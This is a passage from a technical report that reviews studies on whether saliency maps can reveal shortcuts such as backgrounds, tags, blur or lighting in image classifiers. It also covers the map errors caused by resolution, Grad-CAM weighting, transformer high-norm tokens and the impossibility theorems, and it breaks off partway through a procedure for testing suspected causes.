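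The results for stripes were similar to those for the tag, but with background blur the known-shortcut values were only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. A map can't show that the classifier relies on sharpness, and even if it highlighted the background, an engineer would probably look for an object there.

The low values may exaggerate the failure, because the right map for blur is unclear. The ideal map marks the blurred area, but a network could detect the blur from the contrast between a sharp hand and its soft surroundings, and a faithful map would then highlight the outline of the hand. The paper's figures may also be inconsistent. A table in the appendix lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur in the hand X-rays, under a label that the paper doesn't define. For the tag, the values under that label are close to the known-shortcut values, so the label may refer to the same comparison.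 If so, the two tables for blur contradict each other.

These figures measure how similar two maps look, not how often someone draws the wrong conclusion from a map, so they aren't error rates. Working out how often a highlighted shortcut is real would take both error rates and an estimate of how common the shortcut is. Suppose 10 out of 100 sign classifiers rely on stickers, and a map highlights the sticker for 90% of those 10 and 60% of the other 90. The maps would correctly flag 9 classifiers and falsely flag 54, so only one in seven flagged classifiers would actually rely on stickers.

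### Do clean images give a warning?

An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may have only images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that the maps then give no indication of a visible shortcut. But by their own rule of thumb, most of the values for the tag contradict this conclusion. Guided Backpropagation's maps for the faulty and sound networks did look alike, with values of 0.64 to 0.75. The other three methods had values of only 0.32 to 0.42, which means that their maps for the two networks looked quite different.

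The conclusion may still be right, because an engineer usually has one network and no sound copy to compare it with. If the network's map of a hand X-ray differs from the one a sound network would produce, she can't use the difference as a warning unless she knows what the sound network's map looks like.

She would also have to know how similar the maps of two sound networks usually are. Networks trained from different random starts can give different maps even if neither relies on a shortcut, and the paper does not report how similar such maps are. A similarity of 0.37 would be a strong warning if two sound networks typically scored 0.90, but no warning if they typically scored 0.38. The measure therefore can't show whether the maps of clean images contain a warning, and it doesn't test whether a person could notice one.

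### Two hundred users

Adebayo and colleagues tested that directly with 200 participants. Of these, 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, another 50 knew the subject well, and the rest had little or no familiarity with it. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The experimenters told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues but did not tell the other.

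Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one kind of explanation. SmoothGrad was the only saliency method. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies through example images, such as images with a tag. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Blind, sound network | Blind, faulty network | Informed, sound network | Informed, faulty network |
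|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No method led participants who were unaware of the shortcut to conclusively reject the faulty network. Among participants who were told about it, only those using TCAV did so. TCAV had an advantage because someone had already chosen the shortcut as a concept to test. When Adebayo and colleagues looked only at TCAV's scores for ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, they found no sign of the shortcut either.

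Still, the maps gave the blind participants some help. With SmoothGrad, the median rating for the faulty network was 3, compared with 4 without an explanation, and the paper marks this condition as statistically significant. The median for the sound network stayed at 4, so the participants did not just become warier of both networks, as may have happened with influence functions. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company relying on that rating might well deploy the faulty classifier.

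This result is less encouraging than the husky experiment, where maps helped students identify snow as the shortcut. But Adebayo and colleagues included a good classifier and participants who saw no explanation, so their study better tests whether maps help people tell good classifiers from bad ones.

### A program that reads the maps

A reply to this study asks whether the warning is absent from the maps or whether people just can't see it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reader with a second neural network, which receives a map and has to decide whether it came from a faulty or a sound network. In theory, the lowest loss this reader can reach is

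loss = 1 − D_JS(maps of faulty networks, maps of sound networks)

D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the two groups of maps have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions don't overlap. Cardozo and colleagues found the loss too hard to estimate in practice, so they use the reader's accuracy as their score, where 0.5 is chance.

They used two collections of computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. For each cue they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks. The reader learned from the maps of 70 networks of each kind, and the researchers tested it on the other 30 with new images. For Integrated Gradients, the accuracies were:

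| Planted cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, cue's class without the cue | dSprites, other classes without the cue | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, cue's class without the cue | 3dshapes, other classes without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.799 | 0.837 | 0.590 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.901 | 0.689 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| Noise | 0.717 | 0.857 | 0.610 | 0.987 | 1.00 | 0.984 |

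The maps of clean images therefore contain a warning sign, at least for these simple shapes. The reader was tested on networks it had not seen before, so variation between random starts can't explain its success. This test supplies the comparison that the study by Adebayo and colleagues lacked.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the SSIM measures by creating ideal maps, which marked exactly the right region, and random maps, which contained only noise. The known-shortcut measure was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the random ones, although the reader's accuracy fell from 0.823 with the ideal maps to 0.512 with the random ones. In the earlier study, two images of pure noise had a similarity near 0, so SSIM values evidently depend heavily on how a program scales and compares the maps. For the real dSprites maps, the cause-for-concern measure was about 0.88, which would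 count as high similarity, yet the reader could often tell the maps apart.

An engineer can't easily use this. The reader learned from 140 labelled networks, all trained on the same shapes, and the faulty ones all relied on the same cue, so in that sense its training examples already covered the cue. Someone who knew enough about a suspected cue to train 100 networks on it could instead add the cue to a few photographs and look at the classifier's output.

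It is also unclear what the reader detected. For 3dshapes, it was almost always right even about clean images of unrelated classes, whose maps look normal to a person. Training on a planted cue may change a network in some general way, such as the strength of its gradients, and the reader could detect that without any information about where the cue is. Cardozo and colleagues say that human users often can't perceive the information in the maps, and they call for new techniques to extract it.

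### Blur, brightness and hue as shortcuts

The spurious score shows that a tag is enough to change a network's answer, but not that the network ignores everything else. If a network relies on both the tag and the bones, an accurate map of it would put some weight on the bones, although the ideal map puts none there. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) solved this problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by ensuring that the object didn't help predict the label.

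They took photographs of bird species that networks easily confuse and, in the main experiment, assigned each photograph one of two labels at random. They then altered all the images with the positive label in one of five ways:

- **Blur:** the area outside a central circle loses sharpness.
- **Brightness:** the centre of the image becomes darker.
- **Hue:** the colours shift within a vertical stripe.
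- **Noise:** random pixels replace some of those in a vertical stripe.
- **Watermark:** a short text appears somewhere in a fixed rectangle.

With random labels, a network that uses only the birds has an expected accuracy of 50%. Each test used 200 photographs, and the probability of guessing at least 95% of the labels correctly is less than one in 10⁴⁰. A network that reaches 95% must therefore use the alteration.

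Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, and 70% passed this mark. For each one they calculated the share of absolute attribution inside the "effective region", meaning every pixel the alteration could affect. They used the same region for the unaltered photographs because a network can also treat a missing watermark as evidence for the negative label. The share should be close to 100%.

None of the five saliency methods consistently came close to putting all of its attribution in the regions that could help the network predict the label. The best, a gradient-based version of SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, put 69% of its attribution in those regions, which covered 40% of the image on average. The regions thus had about three times as much attribution per pixel as the rest of the image, but nearly a third of the attribution was outside them.

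Some of that weight may be correct, because a saliency map measures contributions to the network's score rather than to its accuracy, and the score can change a little with the bird's plumage even if the predicted class never does. Zhou and colleagues argue that such distractions can account for at most 5% of errors in a network with 95% accuracy. This limits their effect on the predicted classes but not on the scores, so it's hard to tell how much of the stray attribution is due to flaws in the methods.

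Other results are hard to explain this way. As a network's accuracy rises during training, its reliance on the alteration must rise too, but only SHAP with watermarks showed a clear increase in attribution. The trend was weak or erratic for the other combinations of method and alteration. The methods also often detected a watermark's influence better when the watermark was present than when it was absent, so the map for a negative answer could fail to show the real reason for that answer. No method was reliably good at finding faint alterations, which an engineer is least likely to notice without a map.

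In a further test, Zhou and colleagues kept the correct label with probability r, so that the birds became partly useful again. Shapley values then set a minimum for the alteration's share. If only the birds are visible, accuracy is at most r. With the alteration visible it is 1, and with nothing visible it is 0.5. Averaging over the two orders in which the evidence can appear gives

alteration's value = ½ · [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − accuracy with birds only)] ≥ ½ · (1.5 − r)

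The two values add up to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the alteration's share of the attribution is at least 1.5 − r. For example, it should be at least 80% when r = 0.7. As r increased, the share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as expected, but the shares it gave to blur, brightness, hue and noise did not.

The darkened centre is the most relevant case for studying lighting. Zhou and colleagues mention that such differences could arise from the time of day or from artificial light. If all the photographs of deer signs in a training set came from one evening, the dim light would be a shortcut whose effective region is the whole image. Every map would then score 100% without showing that the light was the cue.

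Zhou and colleagues recommend training a network that is certain to use a known feature, and checking that the saliency method highlights it, before using the method on a real classifier. Success with a watermark would not be enough for an engineer who suspects that lighting is causing the failures, because the results differed so much between cues.

### A network with weights set by hand

Random labels force a network to use the planted cue, but not necessarily all of it. In an example from *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), images had designed features in the centre and at the edge, and a network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the central ones. A saliency map that left out the centre would be faithful to that network, but a benchmark based only on the design of the data would count the omission as a mistake.

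They therefore set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand. The network's task is to find the most common foreground colour in an image, which it does by detecting certain colours and counting their pixels. For one colour, the detector computes

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

Each I is 1 if the pixel's red, green or blue value exactly matches the target colour's and 0 otherwise. The sum is 3 only if all three match, so C is 1 for the target colour and 0 for any other. Every pixel of the target colour raises the score by the same amount, and pixels of the competing colours lower the class's rescaled score. The correct map is therefore known exactly, including its signs.

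Even here, the common methods gave visibly different maps. DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT and Shapley values, highlighted the correct patches but gave positive values to some pixels and negative values to adjacent pixels of similar colour. An engineer who used such a map to decide whether the trees raised or lowered the score for "children" could get the wrong answer.

A single failure on a test like this is enough to show that a method is unreliable for at least one network. A method that passes may still fail elsewhere, and the test doesn't measure how often methods fail for trained networks, which may work quite differently from one that counts coloured pixels.

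### Digits on textured backgrounds

Where the suspected shortcut is the background, an engineer would ideally have a method that separates it from the object from the start. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, developed one for segmentation networks, which predict a class for every pixel instead of one for the whole image. Their method keeps the object visible, paints over the surroundings, and looks for the smallest part of the surroundings that has to come back for the network to classify the object as confidently as before. In simplified form, it chooses the map M that minimises

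λ · (size of M) + max(0, score with full image − score with object and M)

The number λ sets the penalty for restoring context. In the additive model 2o + b, hiding the trees lowers the score from 3 to 2, so the method restores them if λ is less than 1. In the either-cue model min(1, o + b), the visible sign alone keeps the score at 1, so the map stays empty, which is correct under the definition of reliance used here.

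To test the method, Hoyer and colleagues made images of handwritten digits with one texture in the upper half of the background and another in the lower half. In the strongly biased version, a particular texture appeared in every image containing a particular digit and in no others. In the weakly biased version, the texture always appeared with that digit but sometimes with others as well. Each version had 50 combinations of digit and texture. To check that the bias had affected the network, the researchers proposed testing it on unbiased images to see whether it segmented that digit much worse.

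Hoyer and colleagues report that their method detected the biased texture and located the correct half of the background. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave noisy maps that did not reflect the bias well, and they call them "ill-suited" for this purpose. The comparison is not neutral, because they tested their own method against other methods that they had adapted to segmentation themselves. The benchmark also favours a method that looks for one connected area of context, since the texture always fills half of the background.

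In one photograph, a network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, and the saliency map marked the surroundings as responsible. When the researchers followed this up by replacing the surroundings with a plain colour, the network labelled the cow correctly. We would expect this result if the surroundings had caused the error, although a plain background is itself unusual and might have affected the answer.

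### Rice leaves from another collection

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows what the correct map is, so researchers sometimes check whether maps differ between right and wrong predictions. Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, tried this with three collections of photographs taken under different conditions. The networks' macro-F1, an average over the classes that is 1 for perfect predictions, fell from 0.719 when the training and test photographs came from the same collection to 0.436 when they came from different ones.

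If reliance on the background caused the errors, one might expect the maps for wrong predictions to put more weight near the edges of the image. Paul drew 12 predictions on new data at random, 6 correct and 6 wrong, and computed Grad-CAM maps for them. The measure was the average weight within 15% of the image's edge, relative to an even map. It averaged 0.875 for correct predictions and 0.765 for wrong ones. The difference was not significant, with a reported p-value of 0.462. (The test statistic in the paper, U = 12, gives about 0.39 for groups of this size, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

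Paul concludes that Grad-CAM is not a reliable diagnostic tool at such sample sizes and considers the direction of the difference a more fundamental problem than the small sample. If the background caused the errors, the wrong predictions should have had more weight at the edges, not less. But with only six predictions in each group, the direction means very little. The standard deviations were 0.209 and 0.311, so the standard error of the difference is

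√(0.209²/6 + 0.311²/6) = 0.15

The observed difference of 0.11 is smaller than its standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.46, where positive numbers mean more edge weight for correct predictions, so the data are compatible with a considerable difference in either direction or with none. Even if the hypothesis is true and wrong predictions have 0.11 more edge weight on average, about a quarter of samples this small would point the other way. Paul would need roughly 90 predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.11.

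The measure would still be flawed with a larger sample. A strip 15% wide along every side covers 51% of the image, so it probably includes parts of many leaves as well as background, and background near the centre isn't counted. Different lighting would also affect the leaf, and the saliency of a network misled by it could fall anywhere in the image.

In the same study, Paul blacked out everything except the leaf, retrained the networks on these images and tested them across collections. With one way of outlining the leaves, the average macro-F1 rose by 0.066 (p = 0.062, 36 comparisons). The comparisons covered 18 combinations of network and collections, each run from two random starts, so they are not fully independent. The result suggests that the background contributed to the errors, but retrained networks can't show what the original ones relied on.

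## Why can a saliency map point to the wrong region?

A saliency map can put weight on the trees behind a road sign even when the classifier doesn't rely on them. We have already seen two causes of such errors, which are that grey patches are unlike the images a network was trained on and that a black baseline hides dark pixels. Other causes come from the map's resolution, how deep networks carry information between parts of an image, and what the methods calculate. Several of these add weight to the background, and the amount can depend on irrelevant details such as the sign's distance from the camera.

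### The geometry of a 7 × 7 map

In many convolutional networks, the last layer has a grid of 7 × 7 cells, and Grad-CAM computes its map there. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell stands for a square of 32 × 32 pixels. To draw the overlay, the software typically uses bilinear interpolation. It places each cell's value at the centre of its square and lets it fall off in a straight line towards the centres of the neighbouring squares. If one cell has the value 1 and all the others are 0, a pixel at a horizontal distance u and a vertical distance v from the centre of that cell gets the value

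(1 − |u|/32) · (1 − |v|/32), for |u| and |v| up to 32

The highlight covers 64 × 64 pixels, four times the area of the cell.

Suppose a distant sign measures 32 × 32 pixels and fills exactly one cell, and the network relies only on the sign. Along each axis, 75% of the map's weight falls within the sign, so 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the total falls on it. The other 44% falls on the background only because the software enlarged the map. If the sign is 16 pixels further down and to the right, it covers a quarter of each of four cells. If all four cells have equal values, only 25% of the weight falls on the sign.

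| Size of the sign | Cells it touches | Grid | Weight on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | Centre of one cell | 7 × 7 | 19% |
| 32 × 32 pixels | Exactly one cell | 7 × 7 | 56% |
| 32 × 32 pixels | A quarter of each of four cells | 7 × 7 | 25% |
| 96 × 96 pixels | Exactly nine cells | 7 × 7 | 84% |
| 32 × 32 pixels | Exactly four cells | 14 × 14 | 77% |
| 32 × 32 pixels | Exactly 64 cells | 56 × 56 | 94% |

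As a car approaches the sign, the background share could therefore fall from 81% to 16% without any change in what the classifier relies on. This can mislead an engineer who compares errors with correct answers. Small, distant signs are harder to read, so misread signs will tend to have higher background shares even if the background played no part in the errors. She should compare signs of similar size. Widening the object mask is less helpful, because catching all of the spill can take a margin of up to 48 pixels. With that margin, the mask for a 32-pixel sign covers a third of the photograph.

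### Sharper maps from earlier layers

Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps are noisy and less specific to the class. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, try to combine the advantages of both. Their method, RefineCAM, computes a map at an early layer and at each of the chosen deeper layers, enlarges them all to the size of the photograph, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

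refined map = L₁ · L₂ · … · L_N

The maps from different layers are multiplied together, so a pixel keeps a high value only if it has one in every map. The early layers supply the detail, and the late layers suppress whatever has little to do with the class. If one map leaves out an important region, the product leaves it out too.

To score the maps, Domeniconi and colleagues use a measure of their own, ARCC, because older measures are easy to fool. One of these, Average Drop, gives its best score to a map that highlights the entire picture. ARCC is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

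- **Removal:** how much more the class probability falls when the program removes the highest-scoring pixels than when it removes the lowest-scoring ones.
- **Coherency:** how closely the map resembles a second map, computed after using the first one to mask the picture.
- **Compactness:** how little of the picture the map highlights.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, refinement raised the score of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, from 0.37 to 0.51 for one convolutional network (ResNet18) and from 0.47 to 0.65 for another (ConvNeXt-Tiny). It lowered the score from 0.15 to 0.07 for the transformer Swin-Tiny. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation, did worse on all four networks after refinement.

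The gains are less impressive than they look, because multiplying maps tends to shrink the highlighted area and ARCC directly rewards small areas. The comparison is also with unrefined maps from the earliest layer, which engineers rarely use, rather than the usual map from the last layer. The researchers created images with known answers by placing geometric shapes on pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books, but they used these images to choose between measures and reported RefineCAM's results only as ARCC scores. RefineCAM probably reduces the spill around a small sign, but whether its maps are more faithful than ordinary Grad-CAM maps remains open.

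### One weight for the whole grid

Grad-CAM can also highlight a region that the classifier cannot use at all. It gives each feature map a single weight, the average gradient over all cells, although the later layers may treat those cells differently. Suppose a feature map has two cells, one on the sign and one on the trees, and both have the value 1. The rest of the network computes the score as

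4 · (value on the sign) + 0 · (value on the trees)

The average gradient is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by 2, so the trees get as much weight as the sign.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this on a trained network. They modified VGG16, an older convolutional design in which every cell of the last grid has its own connections to the next layer. They permanently set all connections from the bottom nine of the grid's 14 rows to zero, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the picture, could not affect the network's output. The network still ranked the right class among its top five for 87.0% of ImageNet test photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same design without this change.

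They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each picture with two animals of the same class, one of them in the blind strip. One set consisted of pasted photographs and the other came from an image generator. For each map Λ they computed

μ = ‖Λ in the blind strip‖ / ‖Λ in the whole picture‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The correct value is 0.

| Method | Pasted pictures | Generated pictures |
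|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.199 | 0.185 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| EigenCAM | 0.517 | 0.558 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |

Each score is the square root of the strip's share of the squared weight. An even map would score √0.24 = 0.49, and a score of 0.227 means the strip holds about 5% of the squared weight. Grad-CAM's error is therefore moderate on average, while EigenCAM, another variant, marks the blind strip more strongly than an even map would. HiResCAM avoids the error because it multiplies each cell by that cell's own gradient. In the two-cell example, it gives 4 to the sign and 0 to the trees.

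This fault cannot occur at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 and similar networks. They average the grid before they compute the class scores, so the gradient is the same in every cell and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps. The fault can occur in networks like VGG16, or when an engineer applies Grad-CAM to an earlier layer.

### Information from elsewhere in the picture

HiResCAM scored perfectly, but its maps missed regions that the network could use. The maps were zero over the bottom 61% of the picture, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the network's output. The lowest row of cells that still had connections covers pixel rows 65 to 80, but its values depend on pixels as far down as row 170. An animal's paw at row 150 could therefore change the class score, and the map would mark this effect more than 60 pixels higher, perhaps on a wall behind the animal.

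A saliency map can point to the wrong region because convolutional layers combine each cell of the feature map with its neighbours. After many layers, a cell holds information from an area much larger than the square it covers on the overlay. A cell over the trees can contain evidence from a sign elsewhere in the image, and the engineer will take the cell's weight to mean that the classifier relies on the trees.

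Self-attention moves information even further, which probably explains why, in Karjauv's two transformers, covering the object removed most of its apparent traces from the background. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients avoid this particular error because they score pixels in the photograph rather than positions in a late layer.

### Background tokens in vision transformers

Some vision transformers seem to use parts of the background as storage. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports isolated bright spots in the attention maps of several models, often on a uniform patch of background. In DINOv2, a transformer that learns from images without labels, these spots belonged to tokens with unusually large norms (the square root of the sum of a token's squared numbers). Most tokens had a norm below 100, but about 2.4% had a norm above 150.

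To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers that received only one token from each picture:

| What the classifier had to predict | Accuracy from an ordinary token | Accuracy from a high-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| The token's position in the picture | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| The class in a collection of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
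| The class in a collection of cars | 10.8% | 85.2% |

A high-norm token holds less information about its own patch but often much more about the whole image. The researchers suggest that the network learns to identify redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store general information. If the token for a patch of sky holds the best evidence about an aircraft, a saliency map of the late layers can highlight the sky even though the evidence came from the aircraft.

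"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposes training the networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. With registers, the high-norm tokens disappeared from the image patches, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) identifies a small group of neurons that determine where the high-norm tokens appear. The researchers edited the activity of about ten neurons in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and could move the bright spots anywhere in the picture, even arranging them in the shape of a heart. When they moved the activity into an extra empty token outside the picture, accuracy on ImageNet did not change (71.3% for the smaller model and 76.4% for the larger). When they deleted the activity in the smaller model, accuracy fell by about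 20%. The network evidently needs this stored information but doesn't need it to be on a particular patch of sky, so a bright spot of this kind is no evidence that the sky matters.

Not all transformers behave this way. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the one-token test on more models. High-norm tokens predicted the ImageNet class better than ordinary ones in the largest DINOv2 (68.3% against 50.0%) and in a small OpenCLIP model (69.5% against 59.2%). In PVT, a transformer that reduces its grid in stages, high-norm tokens did worse (63.5% against 69.3%). The smallest DINOv2 had no clear high-norm tokens. Another version had bright spots in its attention map where the norms were normal. An engineer therefore can't tell from a bright spot alone whether the network uses that patch for storage.

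Registers don't solve the whole problem either. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how similar each patch's token was to the class token, an additional token that summarises the picture. The most similar patch lay inside the box around the object in only 42.7% of photographs for a standard transformer and 41.5% for one with registers. For a ResNet, with the averaged features in place of the class token, the figure was 68.4%.

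Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the photographs themselves. Removing the most similar half did not reduce accuracy, and in one transformer raised it by 1.2%. Removing the least similar patches lowered accuracy by up to 60%. A saliency map made from these similarities would rank regions in nearly the reverse order of how much the classifier needs them.

The background patches are not "shortcuts" as this report defines the term, although the researchers call them that. If the classifier depended on the background pixels, masking them should have hurt its performance. The researchers' explanation is that information about the object spreads into the background tokens during training, and a further experiment supports this. When they restricted attention to small windows, so that information could not travel as far, the most similar patch lay on the object in 59.8% of photographs instead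 of 50.1%. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the spreading also helps the network classify.

### Maps that survive random weights

A saliency map can also look convincing while hardly depending on the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The first replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. The second compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. If the maps stay the same, they can't be evidence of what the network learned from the correct labels.

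"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether saliency maps change when a model's weights are randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, while the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. A method that fails tends to trace edges in the photograph. Trees have many edges, so such a map may highlight them whatever the classifier has learned.

Passing the test is weak evidence by itself that a map is right, because the test detects only maps that don't depend on the model's weights. A map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong region. Grad-CAM, for example, passed the test but highlighted the strip that VGG16 could not use.

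A saliency map that looks similar after the network's weights are randomised is not necessarily wrong, because a network with random weights still responds to the picture. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in a small network with random weights, one convolutional layer and more than 20 filters, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map is positive wherever the picture is not black. The lower bound on this value rises with the brightness of the patch. The expected value is positive because random weights produce positive and negative totals equally often, and Grad-CAM sets the negative ones to zero. If a bright sign stands in front of dark trees, the maps of the random and the trained network may both highlight the sign, although only the trained network recognises it.

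The result of the check therefore depends on the pictures, because two maps are more likely to agree by accident if the object is also the brightest or most detailed part of the scene. It also depends on how the program compares the maps, since dropping the signs of the scores or rescaling them can make different maps look alike. A fairer check would include pictures of a plain object in front of a busy background, where a map that only traces edges would miss the object.

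### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even an exact calculation can fail to answer the engineer's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the baseline's. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

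A single input is enough to see the problem. Let b be the brightness of the background, with b = 1 in the photograph and b = 0 in the baseline. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 1 minus the score at 0. The engineer wants to know what happens if the background gets slightly darker:

| Score | Attribution of b | Change in score when b falls to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | −0.1 |
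| min(1, 2b) | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| min(2b, 2 − 2b) | 0 | +0.2 |

A region can have an attribution of 1 or 0 whether or not the model responds to the change, because the attribution describes the whole path from the baseline and the question is only about the last step. By linearity, the problem extends to models with many inputs, since adding other regions to the score doesn't change the attribution of b.

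The general theorem has two conditions:

1. The input can vary continuously around its value in the photograph, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the question is about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever a model does within that range, the class must contain models that do the same there and continue in straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size with ReLU units meet this condition.

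Now take any rule that looks at the map and decides whether the output changes with the input. Its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly answers "yes", and its specificity is the probability that it correctly answers "no", each for the model on which the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule guarantees 80% sensitivity, it can guarantee at most 20% specificity. Someone who ignored the map and answered "yes" at random 80% of the time would do just as well.

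This result concerns guarantees that hold for all models in the class, and training might produce only models for which the maps are informative. The researchers therefore also tested trained networks on three collections of small images. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the maps could identify the pixels to which the output was most sensitive. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to guessing. This is a serious problem for questions about single pixels, but it is less relevant to an engineer who adds up the weight on a whole row of trees to find out what would happen without them.

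The theorems don't rule out correct results in every case. The common methods are correct for a linear model, and the gradient is also correct for a sufficiently small change. In the table, the gradient would be 1, 0, 0 and −2. The theorem doesn't cover methods that lack completeness or linearity, such as Grad-CAM, but that doesn't make them reliable.

An engineer can also use the same photograph with different surroundings as the baseline. The sign's pixels are then identical in the photograph and the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives them 0. By completeness, the values on the background add up to f(o, b) − f(o, b′), the effect of replacing the background. She can get the same number without a map by running the classifier on both images.

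Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct queries. Suppose an input can vary over a range δ, the score can change at most L times as fast as the input, and the engineer wants to detect a change of at least ε in the score. Trying n random values never gives a false alarm in their setting, and it detects the change with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 queries are enough for a probability of 90%. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary independently, and reaches roughly 20,000 in the paper's example of a ten-pixel watermark.

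### The right region but an unknown property

A map that marks exactly the right pixels still doesn't tell an engineer which property of them mattered. Suppose a pixel on the red border of a warning sign has the values 0.8 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.2 for blue. One model measures redness and another measures brightness:

- **Redness:** R − (G + B)/2 = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6
- **Brightness:** (R + G + B)/2 = 1.2/2 = 0.6

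With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives this pixel 0.6 in both models, so the overlays look the same. If bluish evening light halves the red value, the redness score falls to 0.2, but the brightness score falls only to 0.4. In a grey photograph with 0.4 in all three channels, the redness score would be 0 and the brightness score would still be 0.6. The two models fail under different lighting, but a reader can't tell them apart from the overlays.

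Part of this information is lost when the software adds up the colour channels to draw the map. The attributions are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.1 for redness and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for brightness, but both sets add up to 0.6. An engineer who suspects that the network relies on colour can look at the channels separately, but that won't help her with shape or texture, which consist of relations between pixels. A highlighted triangle might mean that the network recognises its outline, the symbol inside it or the reflective grain of its surface.

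Weight on the background is just as ambiguous. The classifier may be responding to the trees' green colour, darkness or fine texture, or to the fact that trees make a rural road more likely. If it responds to darkness, it may make the same error in front of an unlit house. Kauffmann and colleagues, for example, traced background weight in product photographs to very fine detail, which the map alone did not identify.

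Sharper maps do not remove this uncertainty. Domeniconi and colleagues colour their geometric shapes at random, so colour can't help a network identify them, and they judge a map only by how well it matches the shape's pixels. On signs whose colour does indicate the class, the map for a network that used only colour could get the same score as the map for one that used only shape. RefineCAM may even mislead readers, because it takes its fine detail from early layers, which respond to edges and textures. Its map can therefore follow a sign's outline closely whether or not the classifier relies on that outline.

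## How can a suspected cause of failure be tested?

If a saliency map highlights the trees behind a misclassified road sign, an engineer can test whether they led to the error by replacing them and running the classifier again. Even an unreliable map is good enough for finding possible causes, because a wrong guess wastes only the time it takes to test it. The hard part is editing the photograph so that a changed prediction has only one explanation.

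### From a map to a test

A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Sort the errors by condition. She records the light, blur, occlusion and background of every test image and works out an error rate for each condition. Counts alone can mislead. If 60% of the errors come from night photographs, but so do 60% of all the photographs, darkness isn't the problem.
2. Compare the maps of the errors with those of matched correct images. The correct images should show the same type of sign at a similar size, because a small sign loses more of its weight to the background when the software enlarges the map.
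3. State a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, such as "at dusk, trees put 'wildlife crossing' ahead of 'children', but by day they don't".
4. Change only the suspected factor. She replaces the trees with houses and leaves the sign and the light alone.
5. Measure the output. She records the predicted class and the wrong class's lead over the right one, and she counts the correct answers that the change spoils as well as the errors that it corrects.
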